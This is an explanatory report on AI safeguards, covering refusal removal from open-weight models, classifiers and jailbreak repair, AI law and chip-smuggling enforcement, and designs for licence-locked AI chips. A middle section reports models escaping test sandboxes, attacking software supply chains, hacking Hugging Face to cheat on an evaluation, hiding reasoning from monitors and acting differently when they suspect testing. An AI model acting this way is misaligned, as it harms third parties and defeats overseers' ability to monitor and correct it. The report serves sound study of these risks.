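Software safeguards do little to constrain the use of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The person running the model can leave out the classifiers, and no provider can ban their account. Trained refusals are still in the weights, but that person can remove them with further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites AISI's finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to do this.

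Gomes points out that closed models can have the same weakness. Some companies let customers train a private version of a model on their own data. In 2024 researchers used OpenAI's service to undo the refusals of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Unlike a developer that has published a model's weights, however, the provider of a closed model can inspect the data that customers submit or withdraw the service.

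Davies estimates that open-weight models are, overall, 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A flaw in an open-weight model is also permanent, because nobody has to install the developer's corrected version, and people who want the flaw will keep the old one.

Researchers have tried to train refusals that survive further training, but AISI judged in 2025 that these techniques were still inadequate. A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, which aims to keep a model from learning what ordinary safety training teaches it not to reveal. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain sources can prevent a model from acquiring harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says nobody yet knows how precise or effective the method will be in practice.

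Leaving dangerous texts out of a model's training data probably has limits as a safeguard. Someone who has the missing texts could train the model on them, although that takes more knowledge and effort than removing its refusals. The method also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous biological viruses and still have a good programming assistant. Hacking is harder to separate out, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

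How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are. AISI put them four to eight months behind the best closed models in 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The calculation uses general scores, so the gap may be longer for a particular dangerous skill.

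A safeguard on a closed model therefore mostly delays attackers until an open-weight model has the same ability. They can then use that model instead, on any sufficiently powerful chip. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare hospitals, for example, but three months is not long for either.

### When the AI is the adversary

In the tests described so far, people tried to make models break the rules, but in 2026 several models broke out of their intended limits without anyone asking them to.

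*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the four clearest cases, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where others could have installed it.

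The human error made the harm possible, but the models also encountered evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning not what the developer intended, but found no attempt at concealment. The models' training and the sandbox should have backed each other up, but on these occasions both failed. The training failed partly because the models were being tested, and a model that treats its targets as imaginary has less reason to refuse to attack them.

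Other developers had similar incidents, so AISI measured the tendency directly. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026), another AI system simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could affect a real computer. AISI asked Astra only to complete a hacking evaluation. In 29.2% of the simulations, Astra went beyond the permitted targets and attacked software that others depend on (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). For instance, it created fake identities and used them to slip malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such actions, so the figure measures how often the model attempts these attacks without that safeguard.

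Training can greatly reduce such attempts. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). At the lower rate, a thousand such scenarios would still produce about 31 breaches, though agents seldom encounter a sandbox this easy to escape in ordinary work.

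The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't.

If a model tries to escape its sandbox, the sandbox has to withstand a skilled hacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives some idea of how skilled a model can be. AISI built a simulated company network, had its design reviewed for security, and did not deliberately leave a way in. With its hacking safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. About a year earlier, AISI had found that models still struggled with the early stages of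 a similar exercise. A sandbox is smaller and simpler than a company network, so it is easier to defend, but even a careful design review doesn't guarantee that it is secure.

If a model gets out, monitoring may still catch it, and it works better when the monitor can read the model's reasoning. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable than those that also saw its reasoning. This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to sabotage a task. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading them in some tests. Most of this evidence comes from models that were following instructions to hide, so it is weaker evidence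 of how they tend to behave than of what they can do.

### What software can do that a chip cannot

One argument for software safeguards is that they can distinguish requests by their meaning. Answering a question about growing a virus for a vaccine takes about as many operations as answering one about growing a virus for an attack. A chip that counts operations can't distinguish the two, but a classifier often can. Because the classifier learns from examples, it doesn't need a formal definition of harm, which nobody has managed to write.

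Software safeguards also miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused only 66.2% of the harmful requests but answered 99% of the harmless ones. The stricter safeguards thus left more legitimate requests unanswered. The vetted-access schemes can reduce this problem, since software can apply different rules to a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous customer.

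The other advantage of software safeguards is that they can be repaired. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a typical case. With its classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although its predecessor had refused them. SecureBio sent preliminary findings to OpenAI on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, in time for the public release on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers had compensated for a failure in the model's training.

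That case also shows the drawback of software that is easy to change. The flaw was new, introduced when the developer made a better model that lost some of the previous one's resistance. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks decline more generally in GPT-6.2 and adjusted the models' refusals in response. Each new version therefore needs testing again, including for flaws its predecessor didn't have.

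Software safeguards can be repaired quickly after release too, whereas nobody can change the circuits of chips already in use. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, and the US government imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. CybersecAsia reports that Anthropic restored the model with a new classifier, which the company says blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to only one known technique, and attackers will look for others.

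A company can only repair a flaw that it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Some testers have standing arrangements, such as AISI, which began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 as part of an ongoing collaboration not tied to any single launch. A criminal who finds a jailbreak will keep it secret, so a company's ability to fix it quickly doesn't help until someone notices the misuse.

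### Programs that experts failed to break

All the safeguards above depend on neural networks or on ordinary software with undiscovered flaws. Some programs have done much better. From 2013 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a project called HACMS to build vehicle software with mathematical proofs of its security. In a 2015 test, expert attackers started with access to part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system and failed to take over its flight controls in six weeks (Kevin Hartnett, *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, 2016).

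In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) concludes from the project that a defender with enough resources wins a contest confined to software. A proof covers every possible input, so no flaw remains within its scope.

The best-known component of this kind is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a computer separate from each other. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification. They assumed that the processor and memory work as described, that the code that starts the machine is correct, and that attached devices cannot write to memory they shouldn't reach. The Rowhammer attack violates the assumption about memory. The proof also doesn't rule out timing leaks, where one program obtains another's secrets by measuring how long an operation takes. Dalrymple makes similar exceptions for physical and electromagnetic attacks and supply-chain tampering.

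Such proofs can strengthen the sandbox, whose rules about files and connections are exact, but not the refusals, which have no formal specification. The sandbox still needs work because AI models run on specialised chips. Dalrymple says engineers would have to add the software that controls Nvidia's chips to seL4 and verify it, which would take a lot of labour unless AI can do part of it.

A verified sandbox would remove the kind of flaw that a model like GPT-6.2 Astra is good at finding. But it would still enforce incorrect settings, so it would not have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, in which the models didn't need to break out because someone had left the internet connection on.

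## How well do laws hold?

A law cannot correct a wrong setting like the one behind Anthropic's four incidents, but by changing what the people responsible stand to lose, it can give a company a strong reason to look for such mistakes. How well a law holds therefore depends on whether the authorities can find out who broke it, reach them, and take away something they value.

### The tools of law

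Most laws on AI combine several tools. Duties require a company to do something, such as assess a model's risks before releasing it. Disclosure rules make it publish information or send it to a regulator, so that outsiders can notice a breach. Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it. Under US export controls, for example, a company needs a licence to ship an advanced chip to China, and for a long time the government routinely refused licences for the best chips. Liability lets victims claim compensation from whoever harmed them. Fines and prison terms back up the other tools.

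The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million and restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

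### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, analysed lawbreaking as a choice under risk. Let *G* be what someone gains by breaking the law, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance of having to pay it. If that person cares only about the average result in money, the law deters them when

*pF* > *G*.

Advanced chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and resells them for $150 million, gaining $50 million before expenses. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter of diverted chips are detected. If the smuggler also has a one-in-four chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million to outweigh the gain on average. Epoch AI considers detection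 rates from 10% to 80% plausible. The necessary penalty would be $500 million at 10% and $62.5 million at 80%. The real chance of punishment is lower than the chance of detection, because some known cases were reported only by journalists and may never lead to charges.

Few smugglers could pay $200 million, which is one reason they also face prison. But a long sentence doesn't fully make up for a small chance of getting caught. The formula treats doubling *p* and doubling *F* as equally effective, whereas *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) concludes from the evidence that the likelihood of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence.

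For some people *p* is close to zero. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal inside China. A dealer in Shenzhen who never leaves the country therefore has little to fear from American courts, however harsh their sentences. The same goes for a foreign government and for any criminal group it shelters.

Even a company within reach of the courts may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) called this *The Judgment Proof Problem*. For example, a company worth $10 billion might have a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss is $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

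Compensation also comes too late if nothing can undo the harm. A court can fine a company that let its model's weights leak, but it cannot retrieve the copies, and no payment would bring back people killed by an engineered virus. Laws have to prevent such harms, so lawmakers need a sign of danger they can measure beforehand. They have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training.

### Thresholds on training computation

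Under the AI Act, a model above 10²⁵ operations brings its developer extra duties. Ansari lists assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer supplies the figure. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. An outsider who knew *N* and *D* could check the developer's figure, but leading companies usually keep both secret. A false figure would come to light mainly if an employee reported it or a regulator demanded the records.

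The threshold also becomes outdated. According to Ansari, the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, including some no longer near the frontier, and Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and others to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. But better algorithms let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computation and so stay under the threshold. The Commission may change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for updating it automatically.

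Ansari lists distillation and fine-tuning among the ways around such thresholds. Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's answers. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 20 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of answers would take 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about 2% of the threshold, and the model could gain much of the larger one's skill in a chosen field. The Act's preamble partly addresses this by counting computation spent on generating training data towards a model's total. But a company that buys the answers through an ordinary customer account may not know how much computation went into them.

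Fine-tuning leaves a wider gap. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning typically uses far less, so a company can usually remove a model's refusals, the change that matters most for misuse, without taking on those duties.

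The threshold also leaves out the computation spent on each answer, called inference-time computing. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can check the solutions. If the attempts are independent, twenty of them will produce at least one solution about 88% of the time. The repeated attempts make the system much more capable without changing the training figure used for the threshold.

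The Act partly remedies all of these gaps, because crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities match those of models above it, and a developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. Neither question could be settled with a meter in a chip. But the Commission must first learn about the model, and it needs people who can evaluate the model's abilities and risks.

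### Enforcement in Europe and the US states

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

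On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A request for information is the mildest of the office's powers, so it is too early to tell how the office would use the others.

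In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it may not cover models that escape during testing.

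If the Act does apply, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe a fine of up to €600 million. Even the certainty of that fine may not deter a company that expects to earn €1 billion by launching a model a few months sooner. The threat of losing the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

Other parts of the Act are behind schedule. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk uses until December 2027, and for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which national office would act as the contact point for enforcement, but only eight had done so by March 2026.

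In the United States, the main laws on advanced models come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and the law also requires reports of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold, so the law depends more on publicity and whistleblowers than on fines. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

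### Chip exports as a test

US controls on chip exports provide the best evidence of how well law holds against determined evaders, because the buyers have plenty of money and a strong motive. Ansari observes that the controls depend on abilities they don't supply: checking where a chip ends up after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and keeping a barred buyer from renting equivalent computing power.

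Some of the evasion was legal. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips above certain limits on computing speed and connection speed. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. China bought about 237,000 of them before the government closed the gap a year later, according to estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

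Smugglers supplied chips that remained banned. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each sale, the researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that many of the Chinese sellers journalists interviewed used shell companies abroad. Chinese-owned companies based in the United States have also obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

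Officials can visit a data centre and count its servers, but smugglers have prepared decoys. In testimony to Congress in 2025, the policy researcher Gregory Allen described smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. In the largest case so far, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors replicas of servers already sent to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

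Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for those years is 466,000, with a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Measured in computing power, the median is equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It listed alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, about 280,000 H100-equivalents in all, then adjusted the total down for doubtful allegations and up for undiscovered cases. Each known chip represents four diverted chips if the detection rate is 25%, 1.25 if it is 80%, and ten if it is 10%. Epoch AI also multiplied the number of dealers at the Chinese end of the trade (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). Repeatedly drawing random values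 from such ranges produced a spread of possible totals.

The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend heavily on guesses. The 25% detection rate, for example, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of the alleged diversions. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate. But the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), published in December, alleges that the Super Micro defendants diverted servers partly on Megaspeed's behalf, so Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

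ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents provides little independent support, because it builds on a figure for 2024 from CNAS, a think tank whose method Epoch AI also borrowed for its count of dealers. CNAS relied on press reports and on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. When the Super Micro charges became public, that single case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but nobody knows whether the authorities are missing a fifth of them or nine tenths.

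Prosecutions for chip smuggling have grown with the trade. Epoch AI's list includes several cases that prosecutors brought in 2025, one involving 400 older A100 chips and two involving between 1,600 and 1,800 H100s each. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. One of the others, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The December indictment added another defendant, Shuwei Shao.

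In a separate case, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company in October for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026).

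The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the first charges. The longer a scheme runs, the more likely it is to be discovered, and discovery can also expose its earlier shipments. If each shipment had an independent 5% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of exposure over 20 shipments would be 64%. This growing risk strengthens deterrence, but a conviction doesn't recover the chips that have already been delivered.

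The controls have still had an effect. Chinese buyers pay a large premium for smuggled chips and cannot count on Nvidia to repair them. Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Feldgoise argues that no enforcement could stop all smuggling, and that the aim is to break up the large rings. The Commerce Department has also begun requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for US-headquartered businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

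The largest gap in the export rules may be that they generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that this gives the companies access to about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggling. Better enforcement of the existing rules would not close this gap.

### Rules that governments withdrew or never wrote down

A government can also abandon a rule that people are obeying. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Ansari thinks it showed that such reporting is workable, although nobody tested whether it would expose false figures from a developer determined to cheat. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his new term. Executive orders are especially fragile because the next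 president can cancel them without a vote in Congress.

US export policy has reversed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then limited imports of the chip. Later the US government decided to allow sales of the much faster H200, which smugglers had been risking prison to deliver. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that allowing these sales helps Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips with its own. Such reversals can also weaken the remaining rules, because companies have less reason to spend money complying with a rule they expect to disappear.

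State laws face pressure from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 19 November 2026 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Agreements between rival states are even harder to secure. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without an agreed text, each government can interpret the promise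 as it likes, and inspectors would have no terms to check compliance against.

### The case for law

Of the possible adversaries, law best constrains the large companies that build the leading models. They have offices, bank accounts, named executives and customers in many countries, so they cannot easily disappear. Export controls were enough for the US government to bring about the temporary shutdown of Claude Fable 5, without breaking into a server or redesigning a chip.

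Law can also deal with conduct that its drafters didn't foresee. In the Super Micro case, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the country and obstruct justice. Legislators had created most of these offences long before anyone trained an AI model on a chip. But this flexibility means a company may not know what the law requires until a court decides, as the argument over the AI Act and escaped models shows.

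Victims also need law because a sandbox or a locked chip may prevent an injury but can't compensate anyone if it fails. A court can order a developer to pay for the damage its model did, provided the developer has the money. Bot Mutiny already lists a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

Only law can require companies to use hardware and software protections. Classifiers and secure chips cost money and sometimes block paying customers, so a company that adopts them voluntarily may lose business to one that doesn't. A statute can impose the same cost on both companies. The AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them against cyberattacks, and a bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to support location checks. But a legislature can't require a protection in every chip until engineers can build it.

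## How would a rule be built into an AI chip?

Researchers have published designs that cover a rule-enforcing chip from the factory onwards, though much of what they describe has not been built. Most of these designs rely on an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which the chip slows down or stops. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a licensing scheme also needs a meter to count the chip's work and a mechanism to restrict the chip when the allowance runs out. The designs put these parts in different places, which affects how hard each design is to bypass and which rules it can enforce.

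### The life of a licensed chip

The simplest design adds a licence check to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and needs no new circuits. Petrie (2024) proposes this in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a permanent identity number and a private key. Nvidia already fuses such keys into its H100 chips, according to Ansari. The chip uses the key to sign statements about itself, including replies that can help establish its location. It also needs the licensing authority's public key to recognise genuine licences. Petrie puts this public key in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration.

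When the chip starts, it first checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, much as a phone does. This stops the owner from installing custom firmware that lacks the licence check. But official firmware from before the check existed would also carry a genuine signature, so the chip rejects any version below a minimum number, which it stores in a counter that can only go up. Nvidia's documentation describes both protections on the H100. Petrie infers that the H100 could probably support licensing after a firmware update.

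The firmware then looks for a licence, a small file that identifies one chip, has a serial number and sets how many clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days at 1.41 billion cycles a second, the speed of Nvidia's older A100. The chip checks that the licence's signature is genuine, that the identity number matches its own, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. An owner therefore can't forge a licence, share one between chips or use the same one twice.

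If the chip has no valid licence, it blocks computation and issues a licence request. Researchers call the scheme offline licensing because the chip doesn't need an internet connection to get a licence. The owner can collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the authority and load the licences that come back.

As the chip runs, the firmware subtracts cycles from the allowance. At zero, the chip stops and checks for a new licence. The authority can therefore disable a chip by withholding licences, even if the chip has been smuggled into a shielded building where nobody can reliably send it an "off" signal. If an inspector finds some chips missing, the authority stops renewing their licences, and the chips stop working when their current licences run out. An owner who expects a refusal might stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that the authority first require a signed statement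 from the chip that it has used the old ones.

To stop its owner from reusing old licences, the chip can record used ones in memory that the owner cannot reset, but existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this kind. If each licence uses up one bit, 100 bits would allow one licence every 18 days over five years. Longer licences would save memory but make an emergency halt slower. Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number, called a nonce, each time it requests a licence. The authority signs a licence for that nonce only, so old licences don't work and the chip doesn't need a permanent record of them.

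Firmware can't stop someone from opening the case and rewiring the chip, so some designs add an enclosure that detects the intrusion and erases the chip's private key. Without the key, the chip can't sign statements, and the attacker can't use it to send false reports. But the chip might still be able to compute. To enforce a licence, the enclosure must also disable the chip.

### Thousands of small locks

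An attacker may be able to defeat a firmware check with one well-timed voltage disturbance, because the check is a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes avoiding this weakness by spreading thousands of independent security blocks across the chip.

Each block has its own random-number generator, its own allowance and a copy of the authority's public key, which the factory builds into the circuit. The block also performs a small task essential to the chip, such as adding numbers or routing data. The allowance is zero when the chip starts up. The block issues a nonce, checks the licence that comes back and increases its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance is zero, the block does not perform its task, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

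An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the working circuits beside them. The most common focused-ion-beam tools are too coarse for the newest chips, and each chip would need thousands of precise edits. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

The blocks would take up little space. The largest part of each is the signature checker, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add the equivalent of

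(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

Issuing the licences would be a bigger job. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The authority would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, and ten times as many if each chip had 10,000 blocks. Each chip would also have to send out its nonces, about 16 kilobytes for 1,000 blocks. That is very little data, but Petrie acknowledges that data centres with no outside connection may object to any channel that could carry secrets out.

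Many blocks help much less if they share a flaw. Someone who stole the authority's private key could sign licences for every block, and the authority could not replace the matching public key because it is part of the circuit. A design mistake in the signature checker would also affect every block. Petrie recommends dividing signing power among several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several kinds of block on each chip.

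One kind would use no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. A valid licence consists of 50 of these bits, at positions the block picks at random. Petrie estimates that after five years, when old licences may have revealed half of the secret, guessing a licence would take about a year at one attempt per second. This assumes that the attacker always has to guess 25 of the 50 bits, but the positions vary, so some requests will require guessing fewer. For each bit, the attacker has a one-half chance of already knowing it and otherwise a one-half chance of guessing it, which gives a three-quarters chance of getting it right. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, so a successful guess would take about 20 days on average. A larger secret would fix this.

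Petrie's blocks are best suited to controlling whether a chip can run at all. They can also limit how much work it does, but they can't detect how many other chips are working on the same model.

### A second processor in a sealed case

Limiting a whole training run requires tracking many chips together. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. In their design, called flexHEG, an AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a simpler chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip, signs statements about its work and, if its owners or regulators choose, blocks work that breaks a rule. A government could use flexHEG to show a rival that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

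*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours placing the guarantee processor on the only path by which data can enter or leave the AI chip. Nobody then has to trust the AI chip, whose design is usually a trade secret. The guarantee processor's design can be public, so rival countries could both inspect it. The processor can also check the AI chip's work by repeating a random sample of it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 main computing units, so repeating one unit's work would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

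Adding up operations across many chips is hard because the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The correct total is 3,000, but if each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each guarantee processor keep a list with a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced its data. Each transmission includes the sender's list, and the receiver keeps the higher number for each chip. In the example, A's entry stays at 2,000 and B's becomes 1,000, which gives the right total. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange.

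The list alone doesn't stop a developer from splitting up a run. The developer could pause just below the limit, save the half-trained model and load it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that any large amount of incoming data require either an auditor's confirmation of its origin or a waiting period. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and nine waits, which would add more than two years. An honest developer with new training data would also have to wait or submit to an audit.

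The enclosure has to protect both chips from their owner. Its walls could contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when someone cuts through it. Sensors could monitor the mesh, with a battery to keep them running if the power goes off. If they detect a breach, the device could blow fuses throughout the chip, send a destructive surge of current from capacitors, or ignite a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits. Engineers could add the capacitors to an existing product, but the fuses have to be part of the chip's original design.

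A sealed case makes it harder to run a data centre. One of these chips can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an attacker's tools a way in. Technicians can't easily replace a broken part, because a case they can open is easier to attack. False alarms could also be expensive. If each of 100,000 enclosures had one false alarm a century, the data centre would have about 1,000 a year, and each could destroy a working chip.

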